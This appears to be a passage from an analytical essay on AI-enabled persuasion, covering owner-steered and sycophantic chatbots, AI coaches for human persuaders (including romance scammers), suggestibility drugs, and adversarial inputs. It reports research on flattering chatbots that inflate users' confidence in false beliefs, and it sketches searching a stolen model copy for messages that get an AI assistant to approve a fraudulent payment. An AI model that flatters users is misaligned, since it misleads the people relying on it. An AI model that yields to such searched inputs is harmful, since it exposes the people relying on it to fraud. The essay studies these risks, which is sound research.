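Owners and governments can change what a chatbot says. In 2017 two chatbots in China, Microsoft's XiaoBing and Turing Robot's BabyQ, criticised the Communist Party. Barnes reports that their operators took them down and modified them. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. People noticed because the replies were out of place. A change that affected only answers about South African politics would have been much harder to spot.

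These cases show control over chatbots' answers, but they don't show that users' beliefs changed. The closest example of Kokotajlo's full sequence comes from advertising. Microsoft developed XiaoBing (also known as Xiaoice) to form an emotional connection with its users. The Japanese version then promoted products, and supposedly turned far more users into customers than coupons or ordinary advertising did. Barnes reports this claim with some doubt, and it is easier to persuade people to buy a snack than to change their politics.

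The company that runs a companion chatbot can also change its character overnight. Users had little say when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. According to De Freitas and colleagues, they reported something like grief, which shows how attached some of them were.

An owner who wants to steer users' opinions also has to keep them talking, and people like companions that agree with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% of them most wanted to continue with the flattering one. This group tended to say it had understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it had given the most objective advice. A companion that regularly argued with its users about abortion would probably lose many of them.

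The owner could avoid this by steering only where users have no firm opinion, or by leaving facts out. In her central scenario, Barnes expected governments to have bots "gently push opinions on non-central issues". A push might also work best on such issues, judging by the large shifts Lin's team found on an unfamiliar ballot measure.

### Voting advice and personal agents

Attachment matters less when people ask a chatbot for political advice themselves. Just before the American midterm elections, McQue reported for NPR that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). In a Pew survey from earlier in the year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said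 they used them to search for information. That is roughly a fifth of all adults, but it includes searches on every subject, so the share who ask about politics is presumably smaller.

Even a small share of voters following a chatbot's advice could decide a close race. In a local election with 100,000 voters, 5,000 might ask a chatbot whom to choose, and 1,000 might follow its advice. If the chatbot always recommends the same candidate, and half of those 1,000 would have voted for that candidate anyway, the other 500 switch sides and the margin shifts by 1,000 votes, or one percentage point. Friends who give voting advice are also biased, but they don't all favor the same candidate.

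Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both from 2026, act as well as talk, so the company that owns one could sometimes influence the outcome without persuading anyone. If someone asks an agent to subscribe them to a good newspaper, the agent's choice will affect what they read for months, and they may never see the alternatives. But a company can judge an agent by whether it completes tasks, so the company has less reason to prolong conversations. Users can also more easily check whether a subscription went through than whether a political answer was fair.

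### A companion that agrees with everyone

Kokotajlo's argument is hardest to apply to a companion chatbot that nobody is using to promote a particular view. If it tells both supporters and opponents of a new railway line that they are right, it is hardly a persuasion tool, and average support for the railway may not change.

Measured by how often the majority is right, a companion chatbot that only makes people more confident in their answers does no harm. In the earlier example of 101 people answering a question, their mistakes would still be independent.

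The damage appears when people need to change their minds. Suppose someone is 60% sure that the railway will go over budget. They assume that the chatbot agrees with true claims 80% of the time and with false ones 40% of the time, so each agreement should double the odds that they are right. If they treat three agreements as independent evidence, they will become 92% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever they said, they have learned nothing and should still be 60% sure. Their only mistake was assuming that the chatbot agrees less often with false claims.

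*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as seeing only confirming evidence would, making them more confident but no closer to the truth. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can spiral into a false belief.

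Flattery also affects political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which tested novices on problem-solving tasks, found that the less sycophantic of two chatbots turned more of the novices' wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

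The evidence that flattery makes people more closed-minded in general is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on intellectual humility after three weeks, and their participants did not rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found higher self-ratings in shorter experiments, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Flattery may therefore harden the particular beliefs that people discuss with a chatbot without changing their general habits of mind.

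That could still make a society much slower to correct its errors. Imagine that 70% of people believe a false rumour, and each month the published evidence persuades a quarter of the remaining believers to drop it. After six months, 12% of people still believe it. If agreeable companions halve the monthly rate, 31% still do. The society would then also have more trouble agreeing on what to do, because nearly a third of its members would still be acting on the rumour. A rule requiring chatbots to be politically neutral might not prevent this, since a companion that agrees with everyone doesn't favour either side.

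## Coaches: tools that advise a human persuader

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo called a coach a cross between a chatbot, a feed and an analyzer. The persuader gives the coach the conversation so far and everything they know about the target, and the coach suggests what to say.

Kokotajlo thought that chatbots too weak to be good conversation partners might still make good coaches, because they could predict the target's reactions and suggest replies. Chatbots have since become more persuasive in text than champion debaters, so weakness in conversation is no longer much of a reason to use them as coaches. The better reason now is that some people will listen to a person but not to a machine.

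Coaches can help at different points:

- A trainer helps before the conversation, for example by playing the target in a rehearsal.
- A live adviser makes suggestions during the conversation, which the persuader can put into their own words or ignore.
- A ghostwriter drafts text for the persuader to send.

### Training the debaters

After AI had beaten the elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them a training tool built around that AI. The debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations to see how far each had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool, then argued about the same policies again for the same prizes.

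With coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation and wrote 19% more words per message. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5. No debaters returned without coaching for comparison, so even this small increase might have come from practice.

The 54% increase was small in absolute terms. It took the debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, while the AI made about 37. Slow typing was a large part of the gap. At their original pace, the debaters would have needed almost nine minutes to write one reply of the AI's average length, and rehearsal would do little to shorten that time.

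The experiment therefore provides little evidence about live advisers or ghostwriters. The debaters had no help during the conversations, and the software stopped them from pasting in text. A live adviser could have found facts for them on the spot, and a ghostwriter could have written most of their messages.

Elite debaters also had less to learn than most people. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 478 people had practice conversations and received two rounds of AI feedback on habits such as acknowledging feelings and holding back unwanted advice. They then communicated more empathically, and not just because they wrote more. This shows that people followed the feedback, as the debaters did, but not whether the feedback makes anyone more persuasive.

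### Advice during the conversation

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on live advice, which wasn't meant to change anyone's mind about policy. In October 2022, 1,574 Americans chatted online, each paired with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three rewordings of their message at every other turn. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit it, or keep the original.

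Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in unaided chats did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents. But opinions on gun policy moved no further than in unaided chats, and the researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again almost three months later.

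So a live adviser can make someone feel better understood without making them easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a consistent finding that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. But the rewordings deliberately left each message's content unchanged, so an adviser that supplied better arguments might have a larger effect on persuasion.

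People also have to take the advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that usually traded better than people did. In one game the AI recommended each move, in another it commented on the move a player had planned, and in a third it could move for the player. Neither form of advice measurably increased a group's gains. Letting the AI move probably did, though the evidence is weak after correcting for the number of comparisons.

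Players often changed or ignored good recommendations and went back to cautious trades. Waiting for the AI also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn. Even so, 44% said they would choose the version that recommended moves if they played again, and only 19% would choose the version that made moves for them.

Ignoring an AI's advice can be sensible. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites evidence that persistent opponents can easily exploit AI negotiators, which also tend to concede where a human would hold out. The chip game involved little argument, so it is only a rough guide to persuasion. But together with the gun-policy chats, it suggests that people accept help with wording more readily than help with decisions. A coach might therefore be better at polishing a persuader's favourite argument than at getting them to drop it.

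Companies are building tools that advise salespeople during calls, when a slow answer can lose a customer. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (2026) describes a Salesforce system that listens to a call, detects the customer's questions and shows the salesperson an answer in 2.8 seconds on average. Finding the answer by hand typically takes 25 to 65 seconds. These figures don't show whether the system increases sales.

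*SalesRLAgent* (2025) reports a trial in which its developers randomly assigned 217 sales representatives to use either their ordinary tools or those tools plus live guidance. Over 90 days, the guided group's conversion rate was 43.2% higher. Kokotajlo wrote that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be "a big deal", and this one would meet that threshold if independent trials confirmed the result. But the representatives also said the system helped them spot promising customers early, so some of the gain may have come from spending time on people who were already likely to buy.

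### Text that somebody else sends

A ghostwriter leaves the human much less to do. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote its own version from the person's notes, their finished paragraph or just their level of agreement. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their views, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

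Other people read the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' agreement 1.41 points further than the same writers' unassisted paragraphs did. In a game with real money, readers also entrusted writers with 1.56p more, out of 20p, when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

The gain in persuasion was 2.87 points where AI most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it changed this least. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own text was weak, so an AI ghostwriter probably helps a poor writer much more than a champion debater.

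AI help also hides writers' doubt. On a 100-point scale, writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually hesitant came across as 18 points more confident with AI, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3 points. Readers use how confident a writer sounds to decide how much weight to give their opinion. If a neighbour who has barely thought about a new railway line sounds as sure as one who has read the accounts, readers lose a reason to trust the better-informed neighbour more.

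How much time a ghostwriter saves depends on how carefully its user reads the drafts. Reading a 294-word draft takes over a minute at an ordinary pace, not much less than the debaters needed to write their short replies. Someone who sends drafts unread could be almost as fast as a chatbot, and people who edit as rarely as Röttger and colleagues' writers did may end up working this way. Human speed is still a limit in speech, because saying 294 words takes about two minutes, so a tool that advises someone during a face-to-face conversation would have to pick out one or two good facts.

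Political campaigns could easily try ghostwriting, since their volunteers already hold two-way text conversations with voters. The professional canvassers who were less persuasive than AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no such help, so nobody knows how much of the gap ghostwriting would have closed.

### What the human adds

A person who sends every draft without reading it works like a slower chatbot, unless the target responds differently because a human is involved. The most obvious reason a target would is that the two already know each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that relationships can make messages unusually effective. Barnes argued that no campaign can give every voter a friend, but a coach would let it work through the friends voters already have.

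For example, a woman who supports the railway could give a coach ten years of messages from her sceptical brother and ask what would win him over. In earlier experiments, personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, but those chatbots had far less of it. The brother is also more likely to finish reading a message from his sister than one from a chatbot.

A human can also reach people who refuse to deal with a machine. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) summarises a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals, in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers if customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. Telling customers at the start reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Disclosing the use of AI has made little difference in experiments on political persuasion, perhaps because researchers pay participants to stay, while customers can hang up. A salesperson with an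 AI coach would avoid this drop in sales, at least if the law didn't require them to disclose the coach. People can also pass the identity checks that websites use to keep bots out.

Video makes political messages only a little more persuasive, so a human face may matter more for starting a conversation than for persuading someone.

Criminals already use AI to help write messages to their victims. In romance-baiting scams, workers, many of them trafficked, befriend a target by text over weeks or months, and senior staff then talk the target into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and found that scam organisations already used language models widely. OpenAI reports that some scammers pasted messages apparently from their targets into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as the character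 they had invented. This closely resembles the coach that Kokotajlo described.

Most of the scammers' requests were simpler, such as translation. That may be just as valuable, since it lets a worker befriend someone whose language they don't speak. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, one network that targeted men in Indonesia also used OpenAI's models to write internal reports with a projected payout for each target. These accounts show that criminals use such tools, but not how much more money they make as a result.

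AI may soon replace the human persuader in text-based scams. In one scam division with about 300 staff, 87% did the early, largely scripted work of finding victims and gaining their trust. Gressel and colleagues also had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, after telling them that both were human. The AI's requests succeeded 46% of the time and the human's 18%. The study was very small, but if the result holds more widely, scam organisations could automate most of the texting and keep people for video calls and the final stage, when the victim hands over money.

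### Influence on the person being coached

A coach's suggestions can change the persuader's own opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. Those with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone.

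The assistant's slant also affected what participants said they believed afterwards. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant slanted against social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

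*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty. On a five-point scale, participants' attitudes moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That is about an eighth of the scale, roughly the same shift as when a chatbot openly tries to persuade someone. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

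People who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions also moved toward its position. They weren't a random group, but that probably doesn't explain the result. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so self-selection should have left this group further from its position.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers* (2026). They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The AI's suggestions often appeared before writers had finished working out their own ideas. The writers then judged the suggested idea and built on it instead of coming up with one themselves. They still felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text.

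These experiments measured opinions soon after people wrote about the same subject, so the effects may fade. In the eight-week study of covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot, the effects were small. But a campaign volunteer who uses a coach works on one subject for weeks, which is more like the writing experiments than everyday chatbot use. A campaign might welcome the effect because it would make volunteers more committed.

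The company that supplies the coach could use the same effect against its own users. Suppose supporters and opponents of the railway both use its coach, and the company wants the railway built. It could have the coach give opponents well-written arguments about ugly stations and rarely mention the cost. Bhat and colleagues found that when an assistant suggested a topic, writers were more likely to cover it, even in text they wrote themselves. The opponents might therefore campaign on their weaker argument and come to think of it as their own.

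## Drugs that might make people more suggestible

A coach or chatbot might work better on a target who had taken a drug that made them easier to persuade. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo mentioned rumours that scopolamine, a medicine for motion sickness, has this effect. He thought that even if the rumours were false, somebody might invent a similar drug, perhaps one so mild that the target wouldn't notice it. AI could help, since companies already use it to look for new medicines.

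In experiments, no drug has reliably made people adopt a belief that someone else chose. Some drugs have narrower effects that are easy to mistake for this.

### What counts as suggestibility

*LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers*, by Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues, defines suggestibility as how readily a person responds when others try to induce thoughts or actions in them. Several other effects can look the same to an observer. For example, an opponent of the new railway line might take a drug and then sign a petition in favour of it.

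| Effect of the drug | Why they sign | What they think a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation | They are too drowsy to argue | They still oppose the railway |
| Memory loss | They lose track of their objections | They still oppose it, and may not remember signing |
| Lowered inhibition | They sign on impulse | They still oppose it, and regret signing |
| Trust | They believe the person with the petition means well | They may support it while they trust that person |
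| Suggestibility | The idea takes hold because somebody suggested it | They may support it, if the idea outlasts the drug |

A drug can make someone compliant for an hour without changing their beliefs. That may be long enough for a thief to rob them, but a political movement needs people who still agree with it after the drug has worn off. A test of whether a drug helps change beliefs would therefore need to ask people about their beliefs again days or weeks later.

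### Truth serums, scopolamine and MKULTRA

In 1922 Robert House, a Texas doctor, gave two prisoners scopolamine and questioned them. Both denied the charges against them, and juries later acquitted them. House concluded that people could not lie under the drug, but both men may have been innocent, so his test didn't show whether a guilty person could lie under it.

Later interrogators tried barbiturates, a class of sedatives. In a small experiment at Yale University, published in 1951, volunteers invented stories to cover up something shameful they had done, and a psychiatrist questioned them while they were on one of these drugs. Some kept to their stories, while others confessed to things they had never done. These false confessions are the closest truth serums came to persuasion, but the volunteers may not have believed what they said.

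Modern reports about scopolamine come mostly from robbery victims, particularly in Colombia, who handed over their valuables and remembered little afterwards. These reports show that criminals drug people to rob them, but not that scopolamine makes anyone easier to persuade. The drug causes confusion and impairs memory so reliably that researchers use it to study forgetting, and those two effects could explain the robberies. Victims who remember nothing can't say whether the robbers persuaded them, threatened them or took their things.

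The most determined known search for a mind-control drug was MKULTRA, which the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began in 1953. Some of its 149 subprojects gave people LSD without their knowledge. One of those people, the army scientist Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window days later. *LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own* (Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues, 2020) states that nobody has ever shown that LSD works for mind control. The CIA destroyed most of MKULTRA's files in 1973, so the record is incomplete, but if the agency had found such a drug, it would have had good reason to keep using it.

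### LSD and suggestion

Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues revisited the question in 2015 with ten healthy volunteers, who each had one session on LSD and one on a placebo. The researchers asked them to imagine, for example, that an outstretched arm was growing heavy or that they were drinking cool water. The volunteers rated the sensations as more intense on LSD. Carhart-Harris said some suggestions had "a kind of irresistible quality", according to New Scientist's *LSD’s Ability To Make Minds Malleable Revisited*.

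The questionnaire the researchers used measures how vividly people experience something they are deliberately trying to imagine, as *Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale (CIS)* explains. This is very different from changing one's mind about a tax. The researchers didn't tell volunteers which session included LSD, but LSD is hard to mistake for a placebo, so expectations may also have raised the ratings.

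By 2022 there were only three studies of psychedelics and suggestibility, according to *A neurobiological perspective on social influence*. The one by Duerler and colleagues came closest to testing persuasion. Their 24 volunteers rated works of art, saw how a group had rated them, and then rated them again. LSD moved people further towards the group's opinion than a placebo did when that opinion was already close to their own, but it made no clear difference when the group strongly disagreed with them. A drug like this might help a persuader sway people who already mostly agree, but it would be little use for converting opponents.

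### Oxytocin and trust

A drug that increased trust could be as useful to a persuader as one that increased suggestibility. The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that influences social behaviour. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues tested it with the trust game. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. In the 2005 study, the 29 men given oxytocin sent about 17% more than the 29 given a placebo.

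By 2015 six studies had failed to replicate this result, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. An earlier experiment had found that oxytocin made people much less careful about sealing an envelope of confidential information about themselves. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) failed twice to reproduce that finding in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*.

In 2020, Fehr, Carolyn Declerck and others published a much larger replication, with 677 men. The University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?* explains that some of the men sat at a table together before the game and could talk, while others never met. Oxytocin did not make the men who had met more trusting. Declerck and her colleagues concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

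They also noticed a possible effect among generally distrustful men who had not met the other players. Patterns found by searching through subgroups are often due to chance, but this one held up in an experiment designed to test it, which Fehr, Declerck and two colleagues reported in August 2026. Among 359 distrustful men, those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to an anonymous stranger, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*.

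Distrustful people are the ones a fraudster would most like to influence. But this effect has appeared only between people who never met, which is very different from talking face to face. We don't know whether it extends to women, and *The impact of oxytocin on emotion recognition and trust* found no effect on trusting behaviour in a general sample of young women. Someone who sends a stranger 15% more money in a game also won't necessarily believe what the stranger says.

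### Lasting changes in belief

People often describe a psychedelic trip as life-changing, so psychedelics are the drugs most likely to change beliefs permanently. Estimates of the size of this change depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

*A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) surveyed 1,606 people. The share who thought insects were conscious rose from 33% before a psychedelic trip to 57% after it. However, the survey included only people who said a trip had changed their beliefs, and they reported their earlier beliefs from memory.

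Studies that question people before as well as after they take a psychedelic find less change in their beliefs. *Do Psychedelics Really Change Beliefs?* (Pickard, 2025) describes a study of 657 people who planned to take psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms. Afterwards they attributed more consciousness to animals and plants, but they were no more or less likely to be religious, and their views on whether the mind is physical barely changed.

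*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer change among people who attended psychedelic ceremonies. They moved away from the view that everything is physical, with an effect size of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). Only 122 of the 866 respondents contributed to these figures, and there was no control group. The researchers also analysed a randomised trial in which 30 depressed patients received psilocybin therapy and 29 took a standard antidepressant. Only the psilocybin group's beliefs shifted, but the difference between the groups barely passed a lenient statistical test.

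The same pattern appears within a single trial. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 healthy people who took psilocybin with 29 who took a placebo. When asked twelve weeks later how they had changed, the psilocybin groups reported more concern for others and more appreciation of life, by about 0.4 to 0.6 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But a personality questionnaire that everyone completed before and after showed no difference. People may change in ways that such questionnaires miss, or they may overestimate how much a memorable experience has changed them.

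Evidence that psychedelics change political attitudes is weaker still. Earlier research had suggested that they make people less authoritarian, but *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in any of three studies, one of them a randomised trial.

None of these studies had anyone arguing for a particular belief, and the direction of any change in belief may depend on the people present. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* describes a man called Adrien taking part in rituals at a centre called Takiwasi, where suggestions from people he regarded as authorities gradually shaped both his visions and how he interpreted them. In Timmermann and colleagues' survey, people who felt emotionally in tune with the others at the ceremony changed their beliefs more. A case study and a correlation can't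 settle this, but they are consistent with Kokotajlo's guess that a drug would work better alongside a persuader than alone.

### The overhang argument

Kokotajlo gave a reason not to be reassured by the lack of persuasion drugs so far. He thought there might be an "overhang", meaning unused potential that the first serious attempt could quickly exploit. His argument has four steps:

1. Hardly anyone has looked for persuasion drugs, because the search is expensive, immoral and may fail.
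2. Technology is making the search cheaper and more likely to succeed.
3. Eventually somebody will try.
4. They will then make rapid progress, using tools that others developed for different purposes.

There has been some research into drugs that make people more suggestible, but not much. MKULTRA lasted about twenty years, although Barnes writes in *Risks from AI persuasion* that it didn't seem especially careful or effective. Doctors and recreational users have also tried hundreds of mind-altering substances for other reasons. Somebody would probably have noticed a drug that made people believe whatever they heard, but they could have missed a subtler one.

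AI has made part of the search for new drugs cheaper. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in a lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the most successful group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

Anyone looking for a persuasion drug would lack the protein target and machine-measurable outcome that Insilico had. The closest lead comes from Duerler and colleagues, who found that blocking one type of serotonin receptor prevented LSD from changing how the brain responded to other people's opinions. But this also prevented the rest of the psychedelic experience, so it doesn't show that a drug could make people suggestible without their noticing. Animals can't report a change of opinion, so researchers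 would have to test candidate drugs on people. As with campaign messages, AI would make it cheap to generate candidate drugs, but testing them would still be expensive.

Somebody may well try anyway. A government could test drugs on people without their consent, as the CIA did. A company could also lawfully develop such a drug as a medicine, because Carhart-Harris and colleagues think that greater suggestibility might help patients benefit from psychotherapy. Lawful trials of psychedelics already exist, such as the one in King's College London's *Promising results from first UK trial of psilocybin for depression* (2026). These trials are designed to treat illness, but researchers can add questions about beliefs and values, so the trials could also produce evidence about persuasion.

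The claim of rapid progress is the weakest part of the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of conversations to train on, whereas the drug experiments described above had between 10 and 677 participants. Every new drug needs safety tests and medical supervision, and testing whether a belief lasts takes weeks. Barnes points out that drugs and brain damage can make people completely convinced of something, but that it seems much harder to make them believe something that somebody else has chosen. Cheaper drug discovery therefore makes an attempt more likely, but gives little reason to expect quick success.

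### Secret and willing use

Secretly drugging someone can kill or traumatise them, but it is much less of a threat to a whole society, because somebody has to get close to each victim and risk being caught. If each attempt had a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the operation, the chance of it staying secret through 5,000 attempts would be less than 1%, and those attempts would reach only one in 10,000 adults in a country with 50 million. A single victim could matter more if they were, for example, a minister about to sign a treaty, although the minister could repudiate the signature afterwards.

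Nobody needs to drug people secretly if they take the drug willingly. Graham et al. (2026) cite a national survey from 2023/24 in which 3.1% of adults had used hallucinogens in the past year, up from 2.0%. In a country with 50 million adults, 3.1% would be about 1.5 million people. Far more people drink alcohol, which Kokotajlo mentions as a drug that lowers inhibitions. Societies have long coped with people making decisions while drinking, so a new drug would have to be considerably more potent than alcohol to make much difference.

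Voluntary drug use would be better suited to strengthening the beliefs of a group's own members than to converting outsiders, who would first have to agree to take the drug with the group. Hedrih (2025), in *Religious leaders become more effective after two supported psilocybin sessions*, reports that clergy from several religions felt more positive about their own faith six months after taking psilocybin. The clergy had volunteered and were rating themselves, but the results fit Duerler and colleagues' finding that LSD shifts people towards opinions already close to their own.

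Patients who agree to psychedelic therapy for depression have not agreed to a change of worldview. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that clinics may have a duty to warn patients that their beliefs could change. Researchers quoted by the magazine Filter worry that organisations could use the therapy to convert or coerce people.

Some people already use chatbots for company during psychedelic trips. A sycophantic chatbot might confirm whatever idea the person has just had. None of the experiments above tested a drug and a chatbot together.

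## Adversarial inputs: messages found by search

The last of Kokotajlo's six tools is the adversarial input, a message or image found by search. He called it the "Imperius Curse", after the Harry Potter spell that puts its victim under someone else's control. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he imagined an input that could make its target agree to a request, adopt an ideology or even change sides in a conflict. The evidence so far mostly supports his guess that such inputs might work on AI systems but not on humans, although people can also mislead AI systems by much simpler means.

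### How the search works

The best-studied adversarial inputs are images. An image classifier is a program that assigns a probability to each possible label, such as "elephant" or "clock". Changing the colour of one pixel changes these probabilities very slightly. Someone who wants the classifier to label an elephant as a clock can calculate which tiny changes make "clock" more likely, apply them all, and repeat. They usually also limit how much any pixel can change from the original. People still see an elephant, perhaps with some faint noise, but the classifier assigns a high probability to "clock".

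Kokotajlo expected such inputs to work on AI systems because an attacker could steal a copy of one and experiment on it. Suppose one message in 100,000 would make a company's AI assistant approve a fraudulent payment. Someone with a copy could try a few hundred thousand messages, resetting the copy each time so it kept no memory of earlier attempts. They would then send the real assistant only a message that had worked. A fraudster who tried this on a human accountant would get a few attempts before the accountant reported them.

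An input found by searching on an inexact copy of a model can still fool the original. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that images made to fool one neural network often fool others that learned from different data. Because millions of people use the same few AI models, an input that worked on one person's assistant might work on many others.

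### Images that nudge people

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether images altered to cause errors in neural networks affect people. In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people compared two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. The researchers asked which omelette looked more like a cat.

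The smallest alterations in that experiment changed each pixel by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. With these, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger alterations affected people more, and the average across all sizes was about 56%. People's choices also depended on whether the researchers asked about a cat or a truck, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

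*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined earlier evidence that people can tell which label a machine will give an adversarial image. Agreement between people and machines was weak, and it fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which labels people could choose from. Some participants had probably made educated guesses from features such as colour. The alterations in the newer experiments were much subtler, which makes such guesses harder.

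Even so, an effect of two percentage points on a question about which omelette picture looks more like a cat is far from overriding someone's judgment. People had no other reason to prefer either picture, whereas voters usually have several reasons to prefer a candidate. People also made few mistakes when asked what an altered photograph showed. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone might be able to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy this way, but they didn't test it.

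### Searching a model of a person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got larger effects by a different method. Training a program against real people would have taken far too long, so they used a substitute:

1. They trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game until it could predict people's choices.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network's choices.
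3. They let the adversary play against new people.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and sometimes won a small reward. The adversary had to make them prefer a target side while placing exactly 25 rewards on each side. It placed rewards on the target side when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. The 157 participants chose the target side 70% of the time.

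In the second game, people had to press a key for most shapes but hold back for a few rare ones. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 attempts. The third game was a ten-round version of the trust game from the oxytocin experiments. An adversary trained to make the most money repaid people generously at first, then kept more and more, and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

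None of these games measured what people believed about the world, and the adversary controlled what happened to the players, which a persuader usually can't do. But the first game resembles selective reporting. Both sides offered equal rewards, and people came to favour one because of which rewards they saw.

The method needs a good model of people. In simulations, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the human-trained network to choose the favoured side only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

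Kokotajlo thought humans were protected because a persuader can't copy and reset them. An accurate enough model of a particular person would remove that obstacle, because the persuader could copy and reset the model without the person noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots already did a small search of this kind when they used a reward model, which was a rough model of how people respond, to choose among drafts.

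Even a search of a million messages might not make persuasion much more effective. If messages' effects vary about as much as those of the campaign ads described earlier and follow a bell curve, the best of a million would beat an average one by only about 2.4 points, even if the model predicted every effect perfectly. If its predictions correlated 0.2 with the true effects, the gain would be about 0.5 points. A search would be much more dangerous if a few messages were far more powerful than the bell curve implies, as some images are when used to fool image classifiers. Nobody has found such a message for people, though no one has yet had a model good enough for a proper search.

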